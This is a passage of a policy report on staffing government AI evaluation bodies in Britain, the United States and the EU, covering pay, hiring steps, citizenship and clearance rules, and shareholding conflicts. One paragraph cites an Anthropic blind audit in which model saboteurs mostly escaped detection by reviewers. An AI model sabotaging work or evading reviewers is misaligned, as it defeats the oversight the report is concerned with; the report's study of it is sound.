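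The discount *D* is the same for every worker, but less skilled workers produce fewer successes, so each success costs the regulator less. In Bond and Glode's example, *p* is 300, *D* is 50, and the probability of success is two thirds for a skilled worker and one third for a less skilled one. Banks pay 200 for the skilled worker and 100 for the less skilled one, while the regulator has to pay 150 and 50. The skilled worker is therefore twice as productive but costs the regulator three times as much. With a budget of 300, the regulator could hire two skilled people and expect 1.33 successful investigations, or hire six less skilled people and expect two.

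Bond and Glode conclude that a banking regulator hires skilled people only once it has run out of less skilled ones to hire. A larger budget buys more supervision, but the skill gap between regulators and bankers remains. When banking becomes more profitable, the regulator loses its most skilled staff first, detection gets worse and misconduct increases.

Under the same formula, a sense of mission offsets a smaller share of company pay in a boom. If *p* triples to 900 and *D* stays at 50, the less skilled worker costs the regulator 250 instead of 50, and a budget of 300 pays for 0.4 successful investigations instead of two. Frontier AI has had a boom of this kind, and the satisfaction of public service has presumably not tripled along with company pay.

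Two extensions of the model also apply to AI. In one, workers dislike risk and employers can't observe skill directly, so banks use performance pay to attract skilled workers, while regulators mostly pay a fixed salary. Equity works similarly at AI companies because its value depends on the company's performance. In the other, young people join the regulator to learn, and those who become skilled leave for a bank. Bond and Glode therefore warn that banning such moves would make young regulators more expensive to hire.

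### Where AI differs from banking

In Bond and Glode's model, a regulator who fails at an investigation learns nothing but does no other damage. A reviewer who fails at assessing alignment work may approve a model they should have rejected, and if reviewers make enough of these errors, a developer does better by doing poor work. Hiring more novices would not necessarily help. In Anthropic's blind audit, the summaries exposed only one of three saboteurs, and six people reading the same summaries could all miss the other two. Bond and Glode acknowledge that their result requires workers of different skill to be at least partly interchangeable. Such workers probably are for writing test code or running routine evaluations, but two novices seem unlikely to replace an expert in deciding whether the evidence supports a safety report's conclusion.

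AISI seems to share this view, since allowances make up nearly half of its top salary. It would have little reason to pay these allowances if it wanted the cheapest successful test, as the regulator in the model does.

Bond and Glode suggest that political limits on regulators' pay may have no effect, because the regulator would not have hired the expensive people anyway. In their example, a pay cap of 140 excludes every skilled worker, but a regulator that prefers six cheap workers to two expensive ones loses nothing. If CAISI needs people whose work several cheaper hires could not do, however, its $197,200 pay ceiling is an obstacle, and a bigger budget would not remove it.

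Banks also have little to offer someone who wants to serve the public, whereas some AI companies make that their main appeal. In its alignment advert, Anthropic describes its mission as making AI "safe and beneficial", and the job is to find out how models go wrong. A researcher who cares about safety may find that at least as satisfying as working at AISI, which would make *D* zero or negative. If *D* is −50 in the original example, the regulator must pay skilled staff 250 and less skilled staff 150. A successful investigation then costs 375 with skilled staff and 450 with less skilled staff. The regulator now prefers skilled staff, but a budget of 300 buys only 0.8 successful investigations instead of two. If pay is also capped at 200, the regulator cannot hire skilled staff at all.

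The three public bodies could still recruit if the average *D* were near zero, because some people value public work more than others. Bond and Glode show that the deciding factor is how much the last person hired values it. The bodies need a few hundred specialists between them, so they can fill their posts with the minority who value public work most, provided that enough of those people are also good at the job.

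### Financial regulators freed from the pay scale

The United States has tried paying some regulators more. In 1989 Congress allowed the main federal bank regulators to set pay outside the General Schedule, the standard scale for federal employees, and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. In 2002 it gave similar freedom to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices securities markets. In both cases Congress used other regulators' pay as the benchmark and did not promise to match pay at the banks.

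Retention among bank regulators fell over the following two decades. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of federal and state regulators through published CVs. Of those who started in 1988, the year before the law, 88 per cent stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. More educated regulators were especially likely to leave, according to Tracy's *What Drives the Revolving Door Between the Government and Wall Street?*, a press report on the study.

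This is weak evidence against higher pay. The 2008 group joined during a financial crisis and could soon sell its knowledge of the new rules to banks. The study also includes state regulators, whom the federal law did not cover, and nobody can observe how many people would have left under the old scale. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that exempting regulators from the pay scale does not keep them when industry demand for them is high. Evidence from the SEC supports this. Bond and Glode cite a 2012 study in which about a third of SEC lawyers left for the private sector, and the tougher enforcers tended to be the ones who left.

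Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summarized the same research and reported that more people joined the bank regulators when the economy was doing badly. It also suggested that many joined for "regulatory schooling", to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to industry. If AI follows banking, a slump at the developers would probably help CAISI recruit people more than any likely change to its pay ceiling would. In a boom, a body that trains people well should expect to lose many of them within a few years, even if it raises their pay.

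### Working for less

Some people do take the lower salary. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI before joining. The AI Office pays less than either of the other two bodies, but Transformer reported that the office had hired Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. At least two of the office's staff moved from Brussels to AISI in 2025.

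AISI's recruiting emphasizes benefits that companies can't easily match. Its staff test models from several developers before release, whereas a company's researchers mostly see their own company's models. AISI also promises direct influence on government and freedom to pursue research without pressure to ship a product. These benefits could plausibly attract researchers, but the evidence that they do is mainly individual careers like Irving's, which don't show why someone took the job.

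In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, a federal programme that brings in technologists for one or two years. The America First Policy Institute reports that it drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for cohorts of 1,000. This shows that many technical people are interested in public service, at least for a short time. But expressing interest requires no commitment, and the figure doesn't show how many of them could audit a frontier model.

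A researcher who turns down £260,000 at Anthropic for £110,000 at AISI gives up about £150,000 a year before tax, or £450,000 over three years, as well as the equity. In Bond and Glode's terms, the non-financial benefits of working at AISI would have to be worth at least that much more to this person than those of working at Anthropic. People who have worked at a developer may also have to sell shares they have already earned when they join a government, which adds to the cost of moving.

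Many recruits never choose between government and an AI company, because their alternative is a university. Transformer describes the AI Office's pay as decent by academic standards. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" for people with AI expertise. A public body can therefore recruit capable researchers early in their careers at current pay. The difficulty starts when they become good enough for a developer to want them. The AI Office's pay for a newcomer at grade 14 would match little of a developer's offer, however good their work.

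AISI has more room to respond because it can raise an allowance, but it does not control some of what it offers in place of higher pay. Access to unreleased models is one of its main attractions for recruits, and developers grant that access voluntarily. If a company withdrew it, AISI would lose evidence it needs for its tests and one of the reasons people have to work there for less than half of what AI companies pay.

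## Hiring procedures, citizenship rules and security clearance

Even an experienced alignment researcher who is willing to accept government pay may be ineligible for a post because of citizenship. CAISI employs only US citizens, and the AI Office recruits only citizens of EU countries, though nationality hardly matters for a technical post at AISI. Some posts also require a security clearance (official permission to see classified information, granted after a background check), which can add months to the wait.

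### From advert to first day

Researchers who meet a job's citizenship rules still have to get through the hiring process. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was recruiting for the team that attacks models' safeguards, and it told candidates to expect some or all of six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. The technical assessment can include a take-home coding test, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

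British civil service interviews often use the STAR format, in which candidates describe a situation, task, action and result. AISI tells applicants for non-technical posts that they need not use this format, and tests technical applicants on their code and research. That seems sensible, since a prepared answer about teamwork won't show whether someone can spot a flawed evaluation.

AISI's adverts give a closing date but no timetable for the later stages. Some teams review applications as they arrive, so an early applicant may wait less. Before anyone starts, AISI must complete the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which is the last step for posts that need no clearance. The UK government's *National security vetting* (2024) describes the standard as a check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions, and does not count it as a formal clearance.

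CAISI's procedure, as its job notices describe it, is simpler. Federal agencies normally rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Under direct-hire authority, which covers occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, NIST does neither. It sends everyone who meets the minimum qualifications to the official who makes the choice. NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé. It also asks applicants four questions, but answers are optional and unscored. The notices mention no coding test, so the choice depends heavily on how well the selecting official can judge technical skill.

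NIST (2025) accepted applications for a CAISI research scientist for 25 days in December 2025. NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), a notice for a post that drafts technical guidelines, was open for 20 days in February. Neither notice gives the time from closing date to first day. A successful applicant has to pass a drug test and may face a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. These terms are unappealing for someone leaving a secure and better-paid job. At the end of September 2026, NIST listed all six CAISI teams as not hiring.

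The AI Office recruits from a waiting list. In its 2026 call, the European Commission estimated that it would have about 40 contract posts for AI Act enforcement during 2027, if the budget allowed. Candidates had to register with EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, and fill in a form by 8 September. The Commission keeps the forms in a database and searches it whenever a post becomes vacant. It may then invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but passing doesn't guarantee a job. Someone who applied on the last day could expect to start about four months later at the earliest, or almost 16 months later if their post came up at the end of 2027.

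The contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years. Candidates must also have a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another, so an Irish researcher who speaks only English does not qualify.

### Did slow procedures hold back EU hiring?

In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that hiring at the AI Office took several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, said some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Transformer also reported that pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities slowed hiring further and shrank the pool of candidates. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required such a balance and thought an "implicit political desire" was much more likely.

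The article includes no reply from the Commission to either complaint, only the AI Office's plan to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year. It also gives no count of the candidates who withdrew, and it discloses that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. The complaint about speed is still easier to believe, because candidates under the 2026 call face a wait of at least several months. The evidence for national balancing is much weaker. It consists of one consultant's reading of what politicians want, and nobody in the article identifies a candidate whom the Commission passed over because of nationality.

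Transformer's sources also described hiring problems that faster paperwork would not fix. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few AI experts hold a European nationality and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

### Who each body may employ

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

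The American rule dates from *Executive Order 11935* (Ford, 1976), which barred anyone who was not a US citizen or national from the competitive service, the many federal jobs that people normally enter through open competition. (Nationals are mostly people from American Samoa.) The Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizenship* section retains the ban but lets the Office of Personnel Management make exceptions for temporary appointments, or in specific cases where the efficiency of the service requires one.

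The Department of Commerce (2023), NIST's parent department, has a procedure for a related exception. A manager who finds no qualified citizen can ask to take the post out of the competitive service for as long as a non-citizen holds it. The request must describe the recruitment effort and justify rejecting every other applicant. The department's head of personnel must approve it, then its security office, which assesses the risk, and finally the Office of Personnel Management. The recruit may not have significant management authority. An older guide from USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, adds that the recruit must have the right to work in the United States and must not fall under a yearly ban on paying citizens of many countries.

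A non-citizen could therefore work for a NIST laboratory in principle. CAISI, however, tells applicants that employment requires US citizenship and mentions no exception.

A foreign researcher may still be able to contribute without becoming an employee. NIST's *Foreign Guest Researcher Program* lets foreign nationals work directly with its staff on research projects. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest researcher arrangements among the ways to get involved, but did not specify whether CAISI would accept foreign guests. A guest might help develop a test, but a developer probably would not want the guest to see an unreleased model.

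The AI Office's call requires applicants to be citizens of an EU member state. The EU's employment conditions for contract staff let the hiring authority make an exception, but the call does not offer one.

### How much of the talent pool the rules exclude

In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), the US think tank MacroPolo traced the origins of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the top fifth of AI researchers by its measure, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. Among those who worked at American institutions, the shares were 38 per cent and 37 per cent.

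If the country of first degree stands in for citizenship, CAISI's rule excludes about 82 per cent of this group worldwide and 63 per cent of those already working in the United States. The smaller figure is probably more relevant, since few people would move to America for a job at CAISI. The EU's rule excludes at least 65 per cent worldwide, because only 35 per cent took their first degree outside China and the United States. The true share must be much higher, as that 35 per cent includes Indians, Britons, Canadians and Koreans. AISI's rule for technical posts excludes almost nobody.

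These estimates are rough. Many researchers with foreign degrees have since become US citizens, so 63 per cent is probably too high, although foreign students at American colleges bias the figure in the opposite direction. The conference took place in 2022, and most of its authors did not work on alignment.

The effect of excluding the 63 per cent who are not citizens also depends on how rare the required skill is. Suppose ten people in the United States can do a certain job, and each independently has a 37 per cent chance of being a citizen. The chance that none is a citizen is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. If only three people can do it, the chance is 0.63³, or about 25 per cent. CAISI can therefore probably find enough citizens to write test code and run routine evaluations. The rule is more likely to cause problems when CAISI needs one of the few people who can tell whether a new alignment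 technique works.

### Clearances and how long they take

AISI's careers page mentions three of the five main clearance levels listed by the UK government. The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) covers posts that give access to material of value to terrorists or involve working near public figures at risk. Security Check (SC) allows regular access to SECRET material and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Developed Vetting (DV) allows frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material.

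The checks become more intrusive at each level. For SC, officials look at criminal, security service and credit records. For DV, they also review the applicant's finances in full and interview both the applicant and referees. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the applicant's interview usually lasts about three hours and covers topics including family, foreign travel, drug use and political views.

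Candidates for the AI Security Institute (AISI) usually need at least two years of recent UK residence for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) or Security Check (SC), and at least ten for Developed Vetting (DV), according to its careers page. An August 2026 advert for a post studying AI models used in biology, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, is stricter on SC, for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The post then requires DV, with around ten years of residence. The government's general description of the clearance levels sets no fixed number of years, so there may be some room for judgement in individual cases.

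A residence rule can also exclude British citizens. A Briton who has spent the past six years working for a developer in San Francisco has excellent experience for the job but would not normally meet the five-year condition, whereas a foreign researcher who has spent those years at a London university would.

United Kingdom Security Vetting, the agency that runs the checks, aims to complete 85 per cent of Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and Security Check (SC) cases within 25 days and 85 per cent of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* found that only 7 per cent of DV cases met the target in April 2022, and only 15 per cent of CTC and SC cases did in September 2022. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that the service was stable and consistently met its targets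 (Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). In April 2026 he again said it was meeting them, but declined to disclose detailed waiting times (Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*).

The agency's target may not cover the whole wait, since a department sometimes makes the final decision itself. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) gives a target of a further 95 days for that step, which would bring the total to 190. AISI may well be quicker. The government advises applicants not to leave their current job until they have both the clearance and a confirmed start date. If someone at an AI company needs DV, their employer could therefore have three months or more to make a better offer.

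The American levels closest to SC and DV are Secret and Top Secret. Some posts also require access to "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence that agencies share only with named groups of people. Top Secret clearance with this access is called TS/SCI. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported that Secret clearance took 156 days and Top Secret 227 days in the last quarter of 2025. These figures cover the fastest 90 per cent of cases among private contractors' staff, so the wait for CAISI recruits might be shorter or longer.

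CAISI avoided this delay in one recruitment round by requiring every applicant for a post assessing models' hacking abilities to hold a current TS/SCI clearance. Because an employer has to sponsor a clearance, a citizen who had spent ten years on AI security at a developer but never done classified work could not apply, even if they were willing to wait 227 days for one. NIST listed no clearance requirement for a research scientist who would study AI systems in everyday use. The AI Office's call lists none either, only character references.

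### A researcher who arrived three years ago

The table shows what a hypothetical Brazilian alignment researcher could do for the public body in each of London, Washington and Brussels. The researcher has no other nationality, moved to that city three years ago and has permission to work there.

| Task | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and testing without classified material | Open | Closed to employees; guest research possible in principle | Closed |
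| Work that requires SC or Secret clearance | Open under the two-year guideline, closed under the five-year one | Closed | Closed |
| Work that requires DV or Top Secret clearance | Usually closed for another seven years | Closed | Closed |
| Non-technical posts, such as policy | Closed unless the person meets another civil service criterion | Closed | Closed |

At AISI, the researcher could join the team that attacks models' safeguards, because the September advert has no SC or DV condition. AISI strongly prefers people eligible for CTC on that team, and three years' residence would normally be enough for that. The researcher could spend a career there judging alignment evidence without needing DV, but could not get the biology post.

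Citizenship rules in Washington and Brussels can exclude researchers regardless of their skills. A French researcher with three years in Brussels could apply for any AI Office post that matched their qualifications, but a Brazilian with the same skills and experience would face a citizenship barrier. In Washington, both would face one.

### What the security rules protect

There is a good case for vetting reviewers. They may work on models without the usual safeguards, and they write detailed accounts of how to defeat those safeguards. A hostile government would find both useful. It could also pressure a researcher who has debts or whose family lives within its reach, and the DV interview looks for such vulnerabilities. Developers also have reason to want strict checks, since they share trade secrets voluntarily and could stop if one leaked. NIST has advertised for a research security specialist,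 who must hold a Top Secret clearance, to protect its sensitive data and examine its foreign collaborations (NIST).

A citizenship rule adds less protection than vetting does. Most leading AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree abroad, and US companies can employ them on the same models that CAISI tests. A Brazilian researcher barred from CAISI could still work on unreleased models at one of these companies. The rule does keep that researcher away from American intelligence, but so would requiring a clearance for the relevant posts. It is hardest to justify for jobs that don't involve secrets, such as work on CAISI's study of how businesses use AI.

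Supporters of citizens-only hiring could answer that staff roles change. In a crisis, a body that employs only citizens can move anyone to classified work once they are cleared, while AISI may be unable to move some of its best people. That is a real advantage, although citizens without a clearance are also of little immediate use for such work.

Events at NIST in early 2026 showed that even an unconfirmed restriction can cause an agency to lose expertise. Staff heard, mostly by word of mouth, that foreign researchers could stay for only three years, including time already spent there. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), reviews would begin with people from "high-risk" countries such as China and Iran, and some group leaders expected to lose eight or more team members. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) warned that the policy would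 make it harder for companies to work with NIST in emerging fields that rely on foreign talent.

On 6 March NIST's acting director wrote to staff that there was no such limit. NIST had earlier told the Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) that its changes were meant to minimise "risk to the nation". A NIST source told the outlet that several foreign colleagues were leaving as soon as they could anyway. Most of these accounts come from anonymous staff in physics and measurement laboratories, and CAISI's employees were already citizens. But the episode suggests that guest research is a poor substitute for employment, since NIST could shorten a guest's stay with little warning.

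### When testing becomes classified

In 2026 part of American model testing moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In August the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, took a key role in the voluntary testing programme. Its deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The White House and AI companies also worked secretly on safety measures that month, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The White House completed a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it as of September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News,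 2026).

Secrecy is useful for some tests. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, evaluators may need to compare its answers with classified knowledge, and publishing the results could help an attacker. The NSA also has many people with both hacking skills and the clearances to use them, which CAISI would struggle to match.

The transcripts and training records that reviewers need to assess alignment may be commercially confidential, but they seldom contain state secrets. If the government classifies them along with the cyber results, only people with a security clearance can review them, and few alignment researchers are likely to have one. A US citizen hired without a clearance could wait more than seven months to see the evidence, by which time the developer may have released a newer model. University researchers could not check the work at all.

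Classification would also make it harder for the American and British bodies to help each other. The UK requires SC or DV clearance for certain levels of classified material from other countries. The Brazilian researcher at AISI could test an American model before its release and find a fault in how it behaves, but be unable to read the US government's own findings on it.

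## Conflict-of-interest rules and company shares

A researcher who has the right citizenship and can wait for a security clearance may still own shares in a company that the public body tests. AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, so the people with the most recent experience of training frontier models often stand to gain or lose money from a government's findings about those models. The public body can have a recruit sell or give up the shares (divestiture), or keep the recruit out of decisions that affect them (recusal).

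### Shares that staff cannot easily sell

Equity usually vests, so staff earn it in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves partway through keeps the vested shares and normally loses the rest. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion when the company went public in November 2026, an average of about $44 million each. Early employees probably hold far more than a typical researcher.

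Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they aren't traded on an exchange. The company can usually block a sale to an outsider, so most staff wait for it to organise a sale. Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that Anthropic had reached the public markets before OpenAI, whose staff therefore still depended on such sales.

Even after a company lists on the stock market, its staff may not be able to sell all their shares at once. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that its staff could sell only 10 per cent of theirs on the first day. The rest were covered by a lock-up, a contract that stops existing holders from selling for a time. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the release dates from the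 company's prospectus. Four batches were due between 15 December and 2 February, a much larger one after the annual results, and others over the following year. The share price fell from $111.50 at the first trade to $88.30 by the end of that week. An employee who left for government at that point would have owned shares that were changing quickly in value, and could not have sold most of them.

### American law on acting, pay and tax

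Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances. The rule also covers the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, or any organisation with which the employee is negotiating a job. Giving advice counts as taking part, so a CAISI reviewer with shares in a developer could not comply by advising on a report and letting a colleague sign it.

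The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) summarises the ban as applying where the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. The matter can concern a single company or a whole industry. A researcher with Anthropic shares would have to stay out of CAISI's tests of Anthropic's models, and probably out of drafting a standard for all frontier developers. A poor result in a test of OpenAI's models might help Anthropic as a rival, but whether that effect is direct enough for the ban to apply depends on the case.

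Federal regulations have long exempted small holdings of publicly traded shares, up to $15,000 when the company is a party to the matter and $25,000 when the matter is industry-wide. The higher limit comes to 283 Anthropic shares at $88.30 a share. The exemption does not cover shares in a private company such as OpenAI.

An employee with a larger stake can ask for a waiver. The employee must fully disclose the interest, and the official responsible for the appointment must then decide, in writing and in advance, that it is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of the employee's work. The test is looser for part-time advisory committee members, since the official only has to certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

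Section 208 does not require employees to sell their shares, but a separate ethics regulation lets an agency order a sale if recusal would keep the employee from tasks central to the job, as it would for most reviewers. The employee normally has at most 90 days to sell and must stay out of the affected matters until the sale is complete.

Section 209 of the U.S. Code bars federal employees from taking a salary, or a supplement to one, from anyone but the government for their government work, so Anthropic could not top up a former researcher's pay at CAISI. The law lets employees stay in a former employer's stock bonus plan, and keeping shares they earned earlier does not violate it.

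A developer could also reward the researcher before they leave, for instance by letting unvested shares vest early. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that section 209 did not cover payments that Boeing had made to employees before they joined the government. But someone who receives an exceptional payment of more than $10,000 because they are about to enter government must generally recuse themselves for two years from matters in which the former employer is a party. A reviewer who accepted the early vesting would therefore be unable to check that company's models for two years.

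Under the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, federal employees who have to sell shares can defer tax on the gain if they put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. They first need a certificate of divestiture. The legal opinion *Divestiture of Stock and Purchase of Bonds by Incoming Secretary* explains that the President or the director of the Office of Government Ethics can issue one after finding that the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules. The Code of Federal Regulations doesn't allow a certificate for property already sold, so a researcher who sells all their shares before applying to CAISI can't defer the tax.

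Section 207 restricts what officials may do after leaving government. They may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as one company's contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. For matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also face a one-year cooling-off period during which they may not lobby their old agency. The pay threshold for this ban is just above CAISI's salary ceiling, so the ban generally doesn't apply to ordinary researchers.

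None of these limits stops a reviewer from taking a job at a developer. A reviewer could finish testing a model on Friday and start work at its developer on Monday, as long as someone else at the company handled its dealings with CAISI about that model. The reviewer could not negotiate the job while testing the model, because section 208 treats a prospective employer's interests as the reviewer's own.

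### The EU and British rules

The EU's Staff Regulations govern permanent officials, and similar duties apply to the contract staff the AI Office hires for enforcement. Candidates must declare conflicts before they are hired. Article 11a then bars them from handling any matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. They must report such a matter, and the Commission can reassign it.

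The same article bars staff from keeping or acquiring a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the kind or size of the stake might impair their independence. It sets no monetary threshold, and it can apply even to staff who are not working on a case about that company. Anthropic and OpenAI have clearly been under the Commission's authority since it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. A US government employee may own any number of shares as long as recusal is workable, but an AI Office employee with a large stake probably has to sell.

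The EU also has more control over the jobs its staff take after they leave. For two years after leaving, former staff have to tell their institution about any new job they plan to take. If the job relates to their last three years of work there and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, the job is considered approved.

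Britain has no direct equivalent of section 208. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to use their position to further private interests. More detailed rules in the Civil Service Management Code require them to declare shareholdings they could benefit from through their post, and to stay out of decisions that could affect the value of their investments. Their department can then tell them to keep the shares, sell them or let someone else manage them. Whether an AISI researcher has to sell is therefore mostly up to AISI's managers and the department above them.

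The Business Appointment Rules cover jobs taken after government service. In October 2025 the government abolished the committee that had advised on them, and gave former ministers' cases to the prime minister's independent adviser on standards and those of the most senior civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. Ministers who seriously break the rules can now lose their severance pay. These changes made little difference to ordinary AISI researchers, because the department still decides their cases.

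A researcher needs permission if, for example, they have had official dealings with the new employer or seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. That describes almost anyone who has tested several developers' models before release. The department can impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban, either of which can last up to two years after the person leaves. But the rules have little legal force of their own, so to hold a former researcher to them, the department would rely mainly on the employment contract and the researcher's concern for their reputation.

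### One researcher at each of the three bodies

Suppose a researcher who meets the nationality rules at all three bodies leaves Anthropic on 1 December 2026 with 50,000 vested and 30,000 unvested shares. At $88.30 a share, the vested shares are worth about $4.4 million and the unvested ones about $2.6 million.

| | CAISI | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | Forfeits them under the usual company terms | Forfeits them | Forfeits them |
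| Vested shares | Will probably have to sell, because recusal would remove too much of the job | Must sell if the stake might impair independence, as $4.4 million probably would | Must declare them, and managers decide |
| Work off limits before a sale | Anthropic's models, industry-wide standards, and possibly rivals' models | Any matter in which the stake could impair independence | Any decision that could affect the shares' value |
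| Work off limits after a sale | Anthropic's models until December 2027, unless the agency gives permission | Left to managers' judgement | Left to managers' judgement |

The researcher forfeits the shares by resigning, not because of an ethics rule. The researcher would also lose them by moving to OpenAI, but OpenAI could offer new shares to replace them, and a government cannot.

A researcher who is forced to sell the shares keeps the proceeds after tax and loses only the tax and any later rise in the price. If the shares' cost for tax purposes was $10 each, the gain on 50,000 shares is $3.9 million, and federal tax at the top rate of 23.8 per cent comes to about $930,000. At CAISI, a certificate of divestiture would defer that bill. Britain has no comparable relief for its officials. Giving up the shares without payment would cost the researcher the full $4.4 million, which is more than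 22 years of CAISI's highest salary.

If NIST ordered a sale on the researcher's first day at CAISI, the 90-day deadline would fall around the start of March 2027, when the lock-up might still cover some of the Anthropic shares. NIST can extend the deadline in cases of unusual hardship, but the researcher would have to avoid work on Anthropic's models in the meantime. A researcher with private OpenAI shares would have to wait until OpenAI next let its staff sell.

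A blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what it holds, would not help much here. The researcher knows which shares went in, and American rules still treat them as the researcher's interest until the trustee reports having sold them. A lock-up would normally prevent the trustee from selling them too.

The last row of the table comes from another American regulation. For a year after leaving a company, a federal employee should stay out of matters in which the company is a party if a reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality, unless the agency authorises an exception. So a researcher who had sold every share might still spend most of 2027 unable to review the models they understood best.

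Recusals are hardest to manage in a small team. A regulator might have three people who can lead a review, two with Anthropic shares and one with OpenAI shares. If each is barred from reviewing the company they hold shares in, only one person can review Anthropic's models, and no equally qualified colleague can check the result. If they are also barred from reviewing that company's rivals, none of them can review either company.

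### Collin Burns and CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. He had studied how weaker supervisors can train and oversee stronger models, a problem close to the one CAISI faces. He never settled into the post, and there are two accounts of why.

The Washington Post reported that the government removed Burns after four days. According to MeriTalk, which restated the Post's account, officials asked him to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version, in which the department picked another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through onboarding, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to a note on the story, an earlier version described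 Burns as leaving CAISI.

The accounts disagree about whether Burns had really started, but why the department changed its mind matters more. Commerce explained only that it had decided to go in a different direction, and a spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership. That is compatible with the Post's explanation, which the timing also makes plausible. In February the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (AP, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026), in a dispute over the company's refusal to allow unrestricted military use. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department about reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, who had resigned after three months.

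Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to write the administration's AI Action Plan, said that Burns gave up Anthropic equity to take the job. If so, Burns had already removed the conflict section 208 covers. The one-year rule on former employers could still have kept him out of decisions on Anthropic's models, a serious handicap for a director. But the agency could have authorised him to take part or given those decisions to a deputy. Neither account mentions a legal problem.

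The Post described a political objection to where Burns had worked, which he could not change by selling shares or staying out of particular cases. The objection was short-lived. Curi (2026) reports in *Lutnick* that by early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side" with the administration.

We can't tell from one case how many other researchers it put off, but it shows candidates that they won't get surrendered equity back if the job falls through. A government could reduce that risk by completing its political checks first and asking for a sale only once the appointment is secure. American tax rules already favour that order, since the certificate has to come before the sale.

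### Strict rules, waivers and David Sacks

The argument for making reviewers sell their shares is that their work involves a lot of judgement. When the evidence about a model is ambiguous, a shareholder's lenient conclusion looks the same as an honest one, and nobody else may have the skill to tell them apart. Share ownership also creates a legal risk in the EU, where companies are entitled to impartial treatment. A developer could challenge a fine by showing that an official on the case owned shares in a competitor.

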